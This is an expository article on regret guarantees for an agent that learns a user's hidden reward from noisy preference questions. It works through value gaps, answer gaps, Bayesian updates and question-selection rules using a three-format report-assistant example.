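# Learning a user's hidden reward by asking: regret guarantees for a finite set of candidate rewards, and the role of the gap

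## The problem: acting for a user whose reward is hidden

Reward learning studies automated systems that have to find out what their users want. In most of the theory of sequential decisions, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do, and the system tries to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody has such a function. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain that users often have only an implicit understanding of the objective. Answering email, for example, doesn't come with a score as an Atari game does. The paper proposes learning the reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising the learned function.

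Asking users to state their rewards as numbers works badly. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people find it very hard to turn a preference into an exact figure. A full reward function needs such a figure for every situation and action. People also tend to confuse what is good in itself with what leads to something good. Easier questions, such as which of two options the user prefers, avoid some of these problems, but they take up the user's time and the answers can be wrong. An agent that learns by asking therefore has to weigh the burden of another question against the harm of acting on a mistaken idea of what the user wants.

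### The model

An agent with a finite set of actions works for a user over a horizon of $T$ rounds. A reward function gives each action $a$ a value between 0 and 1, its worth to the user. The agent has $N$ candidate reward functions, the hypotheses $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, and $r_i(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ under $\theta_i$. One of these hypotheses, $\theta^*$, is true. It is the same one in every round, but the agent does not know which.

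In each round the agent either acts or asks:

- If it acts, it chooses an action $a$. The user receives the reward $r_{\theta^*}(a)$, and the agent observes nothing about it.
- If it asks, it puts a query to the user, receives an answer, and pays the query cost $c$.

The cost $c$ covers both the user's time and the work the agent did not do during the round. For simplicity, $c$ is the same under every hypothesis. Letting it vary would change the constants in the results but not how regret grows with $T$.

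The agent starts with a prior, a probability $p_0(i)$ for each hypothesis before any question. After an answer it has a posterior, the revised probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule. If the agent asks query $q$ and hears answer $y$, the new probability of $\theta_i$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(i)\,P(y \mid q, \theta_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{\text{old}}(j)\,P(y \mid q, \theta_j)}.$$

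After the user answers a question, the agent reweights each hypothesis by how probable that answer was under it. Acting does not change the posterior, because the agent observes nothing afterward, whichever of the $N$ hypotheses is true.

### An assistant with three report formats

For example, an assistant might prepare a report each round in format A, B or C. Three reward functions are possible, and each question carries a penalty of $c = 0.5$.

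| Hypothesis | A | B | C | Best format | Loss per round from always choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A | 0.3 |
| $\theta_2$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B | 0 |
| $\theta_3$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | C | 0.4 |

With a prior of one third on each hypothesis, the average rewards are 0.60 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.47 for C. An assistant that never asks would choose B in every round, because it observes nothing that would change these averages. If $\theta_3$ is true, each report earns 0.5 instead of the 0.9 that format C would have earned, so the assistant loses 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

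Rotating among the formats helps only a little. The safest mix is roughly 51% A, 44% C and the rest B, and it loses about 0.32 a round whichever hypothesis is true. No strategy without questions has a smaller worst-case loss.

Suppose the assistant asks one question, and the user replies "C" with probability 0.8 under $\theta_3$ and 0.2 under each of the other two hypotheses. If the reply is "C", Bayes' rule raises the probability of $\theta_3$ from 1/3 to 2/3 and lowers the others to 1/6 each. The average rewards become 0.45 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.68 for C, so the assistant switches to C. If $\theta_3$ is true, the gain from switching makes up for the loss from asking after two rounds. But a user whose reward is $\theta_1$ gives the same reply one time in five, and an assistant that stopped asking then would lose 0.7 in every remaining round, which is worse than if it had never asked.

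### How this differs from a bandit problem

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of several actions, or arms, in each round and observes a reward. Each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, which the algorithm does not know at the start. A typical example is a news site choosing headlines, with clicks as the reward. The site has to balance exploration (trying headlines it knows little about) and exploitation (showing the one that has done best so far). Showing a bad headline loses some clicks, but the site learns from the missing clicks that the headline is bad.

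The report assistant gets no feedback from its actions. Sending format C doesn't reveal how good that choice was, so trying an action that looks inferior only lowers the assistant's expected reward. Whenever it acts, it may as well take the action with the highest average reward under its current posterior. It learns only by asking questions, and the hard decisions are which question to ask and when to stop asking.

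In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study a problem between the two settings, in which the agent sees its reward only in rounds where it incurs a query cost. One of their motivating cases is a clinical trial, where learning how a patient has done takes expensive tests. They too conclude that a bandit agent should try an arm it believes to be inferior only if it will also query the reward. However, their agent acts and queries in the same round, whereas a question to the user takes up a round of its own.

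*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) introduces a closer model, the hidden-utility bandit. Its agent pulls an arm and sees which item comes out, but never sees what the item is worth. To learn that, it must pay a teacher to compare two items, and the teacher's answers are noisy. The agent must also learn which items each arm tends to produce, whereas the assistant in the three-format example knows which format it has sent.

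### Cumulative regret and how fast it grows

Cumulative regret is the total reward that the agent loses over $T$ rounds against an agent that knew the true reward from the start, with the cost of questions included:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the agent asks in round } t,\\[2pt] \max_a r_{\theta^*}(a) - r_{\theta^*}(a_t) & \text{if it takes action } a_t. \end{cases}$$

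The expectation is over the noise in the user's answers and any random choices the agent makes. The true hypothesis stays fixed, so a bound on $R(T)$ that holds for every $\theta^*$ on the list is stronger than a bound on the average over the prior. Slivkins's regret for bandits uses only the second case of this formula. Krueger and colleagues add a query cost to the loss from the action, because both can occur in the same round.

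The most important property of $R(T)$ is how it grows with the horizon. The table gives the usual rates with every constant set to 1, except for the bounded case, which is arbitrarily set to 5.

| Growth of regret | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $T$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 |
| Square-root, $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic, $\ln T$ | 9.2 | 13.8 |
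| Bounded | 5 | 5 |

Linear regret means that the average loss per round never approaches zero. Always choosing B has regret $0.4T$ under $\theta_3$. Asking in every round has regret $0.5T$, and asking once every hundred rounds indefinitely adds $0.005T$. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, prove the corresponding result for their bandit alignment problem, where the agent also never observes its reward. With square-root regret, the average loss approaches zero, but making the horizon a hundred times longer multiplies the total regret by ten. With logarithmic regret, the same extension adds only a fixed amount, 4.6 times the constant multiplying $\ln T$. Slivkins's analysis gives the rate $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for an algorithm that tries every arm equally often and then commits to the one that did best.

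At short horizons, constants can make logarithmic regret larger than square-root regret. At 10,000 rounds, $20 \ln T$ is 184 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100; at a million rounds, they are 276 and 1,000. In bandit problems, the constant in front of the logarithm depends on the gap, the difference in average reward between the best arm and another, and Slivkins notes that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For a fixed number of arms, the same algorithm also satisfies a bound of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ whatever the gaps are. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that algorithms with square-root regret tend to be more stable and robust than those with logarithmic regret. The hidden-reward problem has two gaps: the value gap, which is the smallest loss in reward from a wrong action, and the answer gap, which measures how differently the hypotheses predict the user's answers.

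Some bandit problems allow bounded regret, which stays below a fixed limit however long the learner acts. In *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, Lattimore and Munos (2014) give the example of a company that decides each week whether to buy a new kind of advertising. The company knows its returns without the advertising but not with it. If the advertising is worthwhile, the company should keep buying it, and each purchase provides more evidence of that, so regret can stay bounded. If the advertising loses money, the company should stop, but stopping provides no evidence about the advertising. The company then has to buy it again now and then to check, so its regret grows logarithmically.

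An agent that never sees the reward cannot learn about it by acting. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) also works with a finite list of reward functions, but in an ordinary bandit. For each hypothesis, it defines a competing class of hypotheses that have a different best arm and that the learner could never detect by playing the arm it already thinks best. When no action reveals any reward, every hypothesis with a different best action belongs to this class. The agent could still have bounded regret if the user's answers were never wrong, since a fixed number of suitable questions would then identify the best action. With noisy answers, some chance of a mistaken choice remains after any fixed number of questions, and a mistaken choice adds regret in every round that follows.

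### Where the model comes from

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the best-known formal model of an agent that works for a reward only the human knows. The model is a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The human observes the parameter $\theta$ of the reward function, the robot does not, and both know the prior. The paper proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about $\theta$. When the robot acts alone and learns nothing further, its best policy is to maximise reward under the mean of that belief. The report assistant follows this rule between questions.

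The human in their game also acts, while the user in the finite-list model only answers questions. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$ and the human considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her turn but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The finite-list model leaves out this kind of deliberate teaching. Its user answers with fixed probabilities that depend only on the question and the true hypothesis, which is less realistic but makes it possible to calculate how much the agent learns from each answer. Later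 work on the same family of games does prove regret bounds, though in the version in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward it earns.

The other ancestor is the older literature on preference elicitation. Regan and Boutilier, who call observable reward a "convenient fiction", let a system narrow down a reward function by asking whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number $b$. Each yes or no tightens a bound. They also measure progress by regret, but theirs is a different quantity, minimax regret. For a policy $f$ and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions still possible, with $V_r(f)$ the value of $f$ under reward $r$, it is

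$$\min_f \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[\max_g V_r(g) - V_r(f)\right].$$

Minimax regret is the loss that the most cautious policy could suffer if the worst remaining reward function were the true one. In the report example, with one format fixed for good, the worst-case loss per round is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C, so B is the minimax choice and the minimax regret is 0.4. If the assistant could rule out $\theta_3$, the choice would change to A and the minimax regret would fall to 0.2. Minimax regret depends on what the agent knows at one moment, and it leaves out both the losses that add up over rounds and the loss from asking questions. Cumulative regret includes both and is measured under the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier note that their system faces no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it may ask about any state and action at any time. Some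 of that trade-off returns when a question uses up a round in which the agent could have acted.

Their experiments also show that an agent can find an optimal policy while much of the reward is still uncertain. On randomly generated problems with 50 unknown reward values, their best method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. At that point the remaining ranges of possible reward added up to 67.8% of their original total length. The method had asked mainly about the few values that affected the choice of policy, and never about most of the others.

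## Listing the candidate rewards and measuring the gaps between them

A finite list of rewards suits cases where users fall into a few types. *Sequential Transfer in Multi-armed Bandit with Finite Set of Models* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) gives the example of a tutoring system that doesn't know whether it is teaching remedial, normal or honours students. The paper also shows how to estimate the list from earlier tasks, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tasks. This method learns from observed rewards, so it can't help the report assistant, whose designer has to write down the candidates in advance.

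How hard the learning problem is then depends on the value gap and the answer gap.

### The value gap and the answer gap

The value gap $\Delta$ is the smallest loss, under any candidate reward, from taking an action other than the best one:

$$\Delta_i = \min_{a:\; r_i(a) < \max_b r_i(b)} \left[\max_b r_i(b) - r_i(a)\right], \qquad \Delta = \min_i \Delta_i.$$

In the report example, under $\theta_1$, format A has reward 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.6, so $\Delta_1 = 0.3$. Likewise, $\Delta_2 = 0.2$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.4$, so the smallest gap is $\Delta = 0.2$. Whichever hypothesis is true, each wrong format gives the user at least 0.2 less reward than the best one.

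The formula excludes actions that tie with the best one, because choosing them adds no regret. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, define their gap the same way, but only for the true reward. An agent that doesn't know which reward is true needs a gap that holds for the whole list. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, makes the stronger assumption that each candidate reward has a single best action and that one positive margin holds for all the candidates.

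The answer gap concerns what the agent can observe. For a query $q$ with two possible answers, let $p_i(q)$ be the probability of the first answer under $\theta_i$. Then

$$g(q) = \min_{(i,j)} \left|p_i(q) - p_j(q)\right|,$$

where the minimum runs over the pairs of hypotheses that the agent must tell apart. In the report example that means every pair, since each hypothesis has a different best format. When a query allows more than two answers, the total variation distance takes the place of $|p_i - p_j|$. Jamieson and Jain (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

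In an ordinary bandit the two gaps are closely linked. Azar and colleagues define an "arm gap", which is a value gap, and a "model gap", which is the difference between the average rewards that two hypotheses assign to the same arm. Their algorithm always pulls the best arm of the most optimistic hypothesis that still fits the data. If that hypothesis is wrong and the arm is a poor one, the hypothesis still predicts an average reward at least as high as that of the true best arm. The arm's actual average is lower than the true best arm's by the arm gap, so the observed rewards fall short of the prediction by at least that much on average, and enough pulls will rule the hypothesis out. The report assistant never sees a reward, so a value gap doesn't guarantee that it can rule out a wrong hypothesis unless it also has a suitable question to ask.

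### From rewards to answers

A link function turns a difference in reward into the probability that the user prefers one option to another. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, use the linear link, under which a user with reward $r$ prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + r(a) - r(b)}{2}.$$

Under $\theta_1$, format A is worth 0.7 more than format C, so when asked "A or C?", the user answers "A" with probability 0.85. The table applies the same rule to all three comparisons.

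| Question | Chance of the first option under $\theta_1$ | Under $\theta_2$ | Under $\theta_3$ | Smallest separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 ($\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$) |
| B or C? | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 ($\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$) |
| A or B? | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 ($\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$) |

The value gaps are the same in every row, but the answer gap ranges from 0.20 to zero. An assistant that could only ask "A or B?" would never learn whether $\theta_2$ or $\theta_3$ is true, because B is worth 0.2 more than A under both. It would have to guess between formats B and C, and a wrong guess adds 0.5 to the regret each round under $\theta_2$ and 0.4 under $\theta_3$. The answer gap therefore depends on both the candidate rewards and the questions, so a designer can't calculate it from the rewards alone.

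The smallest separation rises to 0.25 if the assistant can choose the question separately for each pair. "A or B?" separates $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$ by 0.25, and "A or C?" separates each of them from $\theta_3$ by at least 0.45.

There is a general reason why this works. Take two hypotheses $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ with different, unique best actions $a_i$ and $a_j$, and ask the user to choose between those two actions. Under $\theta_i$, action $a_i$ is better by at least $\Delta_i$, so the user picks it with probability at least $\frac12 + \frac{\Delta_i}{2}$. Under $\theta_j$ the user picks it with probability at most $\frac12 - \frac{\Delta_j}{2}$. The two probabilities differ by at least

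$$\frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2} \ge \Delta.$$

So with the linear link, each pair with a positive value gap also has a positive answer gap, as long as the agent may ask the user to compare the two best actions directly. For $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the answer gap equals the bound, $(0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25$.

Kang proves a related result for a much larger class of rewards. The options in each comparison are drawn at random from a fixed reference model, so any pair the model can produce may come up. If acting on one candidate reward would lose at least some fixed amount of reward under another, then the two also differ by a fixed positive amount in how well they predict the user's choices. The proof relies on the class being compact, which means roughly that a finite number of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. It shows that the difference in prediction is positive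 but gives no formula for its size, whereas the bound for the finite list can be worked out by hand.

### Information per answer

The answer gap doesn't quite determine how much the assistant learns from an answer. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two. Suppose $\theta_1$ is true and the assistant asks "A or C?". The answer "A" multiplies the odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$ by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. The answer "C" multiplies them by 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. Because "A" is much more likely, the odds tend to move in favor of $\theta_1$.

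The information per answer is the average change in the logarithm of these odds when $\theta_i$ is true. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions, and for a question with two answers it is

$$D_q(i,j) = p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} + (1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-p_j}.$$

For "A or C?", the information per answer is about 0.10 when $\theta_1$ is true and $\theta_2$ is the alternative, and about 0.12 when the roles are reversed. A guarantee that covers every user must use the smaller figure. Jamieson and Jain prove that information adds up over independent answers, so $n$ answers to the same question carry $n$ times as much information as one. The information per answer therefore determines how many questions the agent needs.

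Pinsker's inequality, which they also prove, connects this quantity to the answer gap:

$$D_q(i,j) \ge 2\left(p_i - p_j\right)^2 \ge 2\,g(q)^2.$$

A positive answer gap guarantees a positive amount of information, but the guaranteed amount shrinks with the square of the gap. "A or C?" has four times the answer gap of "B or C?" (0.20 against 0.05), and each answer to it gives about sixteen times as much information for distinguishing $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$ (0.10 against 0.006).

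Pinsker's bound is nearly exact when both probabilities are close to one half. For "A or B?" under $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, it gives a lower bound of 0.125, and the true value is 0.127. The bound can be far too low when one answer is very rare, because an answer that one hypothesis almost rules out is strong evidence against that hypothesis when it occurs. For example, probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 differ by 0.05, as do 0.70 and 0.75, but an answer carries about nine times as much information in the first case. A designer who knows the answer probabilities should therefore compute $D_q$ itself and use the gap only for proofs and rough estimates.

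### Why small differences in reward make answers nearly random

The other common link is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the user prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Kang uses this link for pairs, as does much of the work on training language models from human preferences.

| Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the better option, linear link | Bradley-Terry link |
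|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.5025 |

Both links approach one half as the difference in reward shrinks to zero. Ailon and colleagues point out that comparing an option with itself yields a fair coin flip and no information.

A small value gap can make the answer gap small too. Suppose the list has two hypotheses. One gives A a reward of 0.51 and B a reward of 0.50, and the other swaps these rewards, so the value gap is 0.01. With the linear link, the user answers "A" with probability 0.505 under one hypothesis and 0.495 under the other. The answer gap is therefore also 0.01, and an answer carries 0.0002 of information, about 1/600 of what "A or B?" provides for separating $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$. Under Bradley-Terry, the answer gap is half as large and the information is a quarter as large.

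The slope of the link determines how much a difference in reward changes the answer probabilities. Ji and colleagues assume that the slope is always at least a known positive constant $\kappa$. If the reward advantage of $a$ over $b$ differs by $x$ between two hypotheses, their answer probabilities differ by at least $\kappa x$. The linear link has slope 0.5 everywhere. The Bradley-Terry slope is 0.25 at zero and falls on either side, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it stays above 0.19.

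It can fall much further for a more decisive user. If every reward difference is multiplied by 20 before applying $\sigma$, the user rarely picks the worse option. "A or C?" then gets the answer "A" more than 99.7% of the time under both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so it is almost useless for telling them apart. "A or B?" gets the answer "A" 99.8% of the time under $\theta_1$ and 1.8% under $\theta_2$, so a single reply is nearly enough to tell which is correct. The best question therefore depends on the link as well as on the rewards.

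The two gaps can also come apart through a third option. In the list below the value gap is 0.01.

| Hypothesis | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_4$ | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\theta_5$ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

With the linear link, "A or B?" separates these hypotheses by only 0.01. "A or C?" separates them by more than 0.20, because they assign very different values to C, even though C is never the right choice. The agent can therefore learn which of A and B is better by asking about C, even when A and B are very close in value. This works only because, in this list, the value of C indicates the order of A and B. If the designer added two more hypotheses with the same values for A and B but the values for C swapped, a question about C would no longer show which of A and B is better.

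The linear link makes calculations like these convenient, and *Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses it too, but it strongly restricts how users can choose. Someone who picks A over B 65% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C exactly 85% of the time. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) calls this kind of model "overly restrictive in practice". A different link would change the numbers in the report example, but not the distinction between the two gaps.

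### Hypotheses that the agent need not tell apart

Telling two hypotheses apart is useful only if their best actions differ. Suppose the designer adds a fourth user type to the original three, with rewards of 0.80 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.20 for C. This user answers "A" to "A or C?" with probability 0.80, compared with 0.85 under $\theta_1$. If the answer gap is computed over all pairs of types, it falls from 0.20 to 0.05 for that question. But the new type and $\theta_1$ both want format A, so confusing them causes no regret. Among pairs that want different formats, the closest is now the new type and $\theta_2$, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.65, so the answer gap is 0.15.

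Merging hypotheses by best action means adding up the posterior probabilities of all those that recommend the same action. The agent still keeps the hypotheses separate when it applies Bayes' rule, since they predict slightly different answers, but it doesn't need to know which one in the group is true. Similarly, in the bandit that Azar and colleagues study, wrong hypotheses can stay on the list to the end without adding regret once the learner is pulling the true best arm. The same reasoning explains how Regan and Boutilier's method could find an optimal policy with most of the reward still uncertain.

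Grouping hypotheses by a shared best action can fail when actions tie for best. For example, three hypotheses might have the best actions A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively. Each pair shares a best action, but no action is best under all three. A simple fix is to choose one best action for each hypothesis beforehand and group by that choice, though this sometimes separates hypotheses that the agent could have left together.

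### What a finer list costs

Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that one of them describes the user well, but it also brings some of them closer together. For a single question with two answers, each of the $N$ hypotheses gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the user picks the first answer. When these probabilities are sorted, the $N-1$ gaps between neighbours add up to at most 1, so at least one gap is no wider than $1/(N-1)$. With 11 hypotheses, some pair differs by at most 0.1, and with 101, some pair differs by at most 0.01.

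Merging hypotheses that recommend the same action relaxes this limit. If the hypotheses recommend $K$ different actions, applying the same argument to one hypothesis from each group shows that the gap is at most $1/(K-1)$. The actual gap may be far smaller, because hypotheses in different groups can be close together.

A second question also helps. Each hypothesis is then a point in a square, with one answer probability along each side. If we divide the square into 100 cells of side 0.1, two of 101 hypotheses must share a cell. This guarantees only that some pair is within 0.1 on both questions, whereas with one question some pair must be within 0.01.

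The real set of possible rewards is often continuous, so the list is an approximation. For three formats, a designer might allow each format's reward to be 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which makes 1,000 hypotheses. Any reward function with values between 0 and 1 is then within $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of one on the list. If the agent acts on the nearest listed reward function, it may overrate the action it takes by up to $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by up to $\varepsilon$, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon = 0.1$ per round. This assumes the agent can find the nearest entry from the user's answers even when the true reward function is not on the list.

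| Step between listed rewards | Hypotheses for three formats | Largest loss over 10,000 rounds | Value gap $\Delta$ | $\ln N$ | $1/\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 13.8 | 10,000 |

The finer list cuts both the largest approximation loss and the value gap by a factor of ten. The number of hypotheses affects Azar and colleagues' regret bound much less than the gap does, because it appears only inside a logarithm, which doubles here, while the inverse square of the gap grows a hundredfold. The number of hypotheses does matter for computation, since ten formats would need ten billion of them even at the coarser spacing.

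Kang handles a continuous class similarly, using its covering number, which is the smallest number of rewards needed so that every reward in the class is within a given distance of at least one of them. The bound again depends on the logarithm of this number. The distance is proportional to the information gap, so a smaller gap requires a finer covering.

If the underlying family of rewards changes continuously from favouring A to favouring B, refining the list cannot preserve a positive value gap. Somewhere in between, two actions must tie for best, and rewards close to that point have arbitrarily small gaps. Kang's assumption of a uniform margin therefore excludes such a family unless the designer removes the rewards near the tie. The class fitted in Kang's own simulation also fails the condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it includes a reward function that is zero everywhere.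 Kang defends the assumption by arguing that users may not reliably distinguish very small differences. That is a good reason to tolerate a mistake between two nearly equal actions, but some users are still nearly indifferent, and the assumption excludes them.

### Several contexts

In many tasks, the best action depends on a context that the agent sees before it acts. For example, the report assistant might know whether a report is for the user's team or the board. Each hypothesis then gives a reward to every combination of context and action, and the value gap is the minimum over contexts as well as hypotheses and actions.

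A single near-tie can determine the value gap, because the gap is a minimum over contexts and isn't weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose the three hypotheses keep their original rewards for team reports, but for board reports $\theta_1$ gives format A 0.71 and format B 0.70. The value gap falls from 0.2 to 0.01, even if the assistant writes a board report only once a year and a mistake there loses almost no reward.

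Kang's simulation used 20,000 contexts and six actions, and required the best action to beat the runner-up by at least 0.2 in every context. In the search for such a problem, 46 randomly generated problems failed before one passed. In that problem the smallest gap was 0.27 and the average was 1.90, on a reward scale that went above 1. Under the Bradley-Terry link, a user would prefer the best action to the runner-up about 87% of the time at the average gap and 57% at the smallest.

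Contexts also limit merging, because two hypotheses can be merged only if they recommend the same action in every context. With three formats and five kinds of report, there can be up to 243 groups.

The answer gap doesn't have to shrink when the value gap does. If the assistant may ask about any context, "A or B?" for a team report still separates $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$ by 0.25, and once it knows which is true, it also knows the right format for the board report. As with the third option, this works only if the list links the user's tastes across contexts. If the list allows every combination of tastes, the assistant has to ask about the board report, where A and B are almost equal under $\theta_1$ and the user's answer is close to a coin flip.

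## Choosing which questions to ask

### Halving the list when answers are reliable

If the user never answers wrongly and the agent may ask any yes-or-no question about the reward, the best plan is to choose each question so that either answer removes half of the remaining hypotheses. With $N$ hypotheses this takes $\log_2 N$ questions, rounded up. No plan can guarantee success with fewer, since $k$ yes-or-no answers have only $2^k$ possible combinations. An agent that asks "is it this one?" about each hypothesis in turn may need $N-1$ questions, because each "no" removes only one. For the 1,000 candidate rewards on the coarser grid for three formats, halving takes 10 questions, while checking one at a time takes up to 999, and about 500 on average if all the candidates are equally likely.

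*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a bandit with the same contrast. Exactly one of $d$ components gives a reward, and each action tests a set of components. Testing half of the remaining components at a time finds the right one in $\log_2 d$ steps. But only an action that tests a single component can be optimal, so an algorithm restricted to possibly optimal actions checks the components one by one.

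Often no question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. If each answer is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of them, narrowing 1,000 hypotheses to one may take 66 questions. The report assistant can only ask the user to compare formats. Reliable comparisons reveal the ranking of the formats but not the size of the differences, which the assistant doesn't need to find the best format. It can ask the user to compare A with B, then the winner with C, and so on. With $K$ actions, $K-1$ reliable comparisons are enough, however many hypotheses there are.

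Choosing which question to ask can be computationally hard even when very few are needed. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs bandit problems in which two queries always suffice to find the best action. The reward from the first query encodes a logical formula, and the second query must be an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the best action in all these problems unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of variables in the formula. A designer who can list every question and hypothesis doesn't face this difficulty, because the agent can score each question against each hypothesis.

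In another of their examples, the list of hypotheses is infinite. Under hypothesis $i$, action $i$ has reward 1, the other ordinary actions have reward 0, and one special action has reward $1/(2i)$. If the answers are exact, trying the special action once identifies the hypothesis. With any amount of Gaussian noise, however, no fixed number of tries is enough for the whole list, because the values $1/(2i)$ get closer together as $i$ grows.

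### Updating on answers that can be wrong

When the user can make mistakes, an answer only shifts probability between hypotheses. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of one third on each hypothesis, asks "A or C?", and hears "A". Under the linear link, the three hypotheses give this answer probabilities of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.20, which add up to 1.70. Because the prior is uniform, Bayes' rule amounts to dividing each number by that sum:

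$$\frac{0.85}{1.70} = 0.50, \qquad \frac{0.65}{1.70} \approx 0.38, \qquad \frac{0.20}{1.70} \approx 0.12.$$

Format A now has the highest average reward, 0.71 compared with 0.66 for B, so an assistant that stopped here would use A and be wrong half the time. If the user had answered "C", the probabilities would have become about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62.

For several answers, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer and rescales at the end. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same update and states the assumption behind it, that the user's answers are independent given the reward. The order of the answers then makes no difference. If the assistant next asks "A or B?" and the user answers "B", the probabilities become 0.37, 0.48 and 0.15, and $\theta_2$ becomes the most probable reward.

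### Scoring the possible questions

A cautious rule is to ask the question with the largest answer gap, so that even the two hypotheses it separates least are as far apart as possible. This protects against the worst case but ignores how probable each hypothesis is, so the agent also needs to exclude hypotheses from the comparison when their probability falls below a threshold.

The most common alternative is to ask the question with the most expected information. If $p(i)$ is the current probability of $\theta_i$ and $\bar P(y \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $y$ averaged over the hypotheses, the expected information is

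$$I(q) = \sum_i p(i) \sum_y P(y \mid q, \theta_i)\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid q, \theta_i)}{\bar P(y \mid q)}.$$

This equals the expected fall in the posterior's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Three equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats.

| Question | Smallest separation, all three hypotheses | Expected information, all three equally likely | Smallest separation without $\theta_3$ | Expected information, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ equally likely |
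|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| B or C? | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| A or B? | 0 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.032 |

Both rules begin with "A or C?" and switch to "A or B?" once $\theta_3$ is ruled out. The switch helps because, with only $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ left, "A or B?" provides more information per answer than "A or C?" does (0.127 nats versus 0.101 if $\theta_1$ is true, and 0.129 versus 0.122 if $\theta_2$ is true). An assistant that kept asking "A or C?" would still learn the right format, but it would need about a quarter more answers if $\theta_1$ is true.

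The expected-information rule doesn't need a threshold for dropping $\theta_3$, but it switches questions late. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ stay equally likely, it selects "A or C?" until the probability of $\theta_3$ is below about 0.7%.

As Ellis and colleagues argue, expected information can be the wrong target because it also rewards distinguishing hypotheses that lead to the same behaviour. If only $\theta_1$ and the fourth user type from the earlier example remain, every comparison still has positive expected information, but both users want format A, so no answer could change what the assistant does. Russo and Van Roy avoid this by measuring information about the best action, which is zero here.

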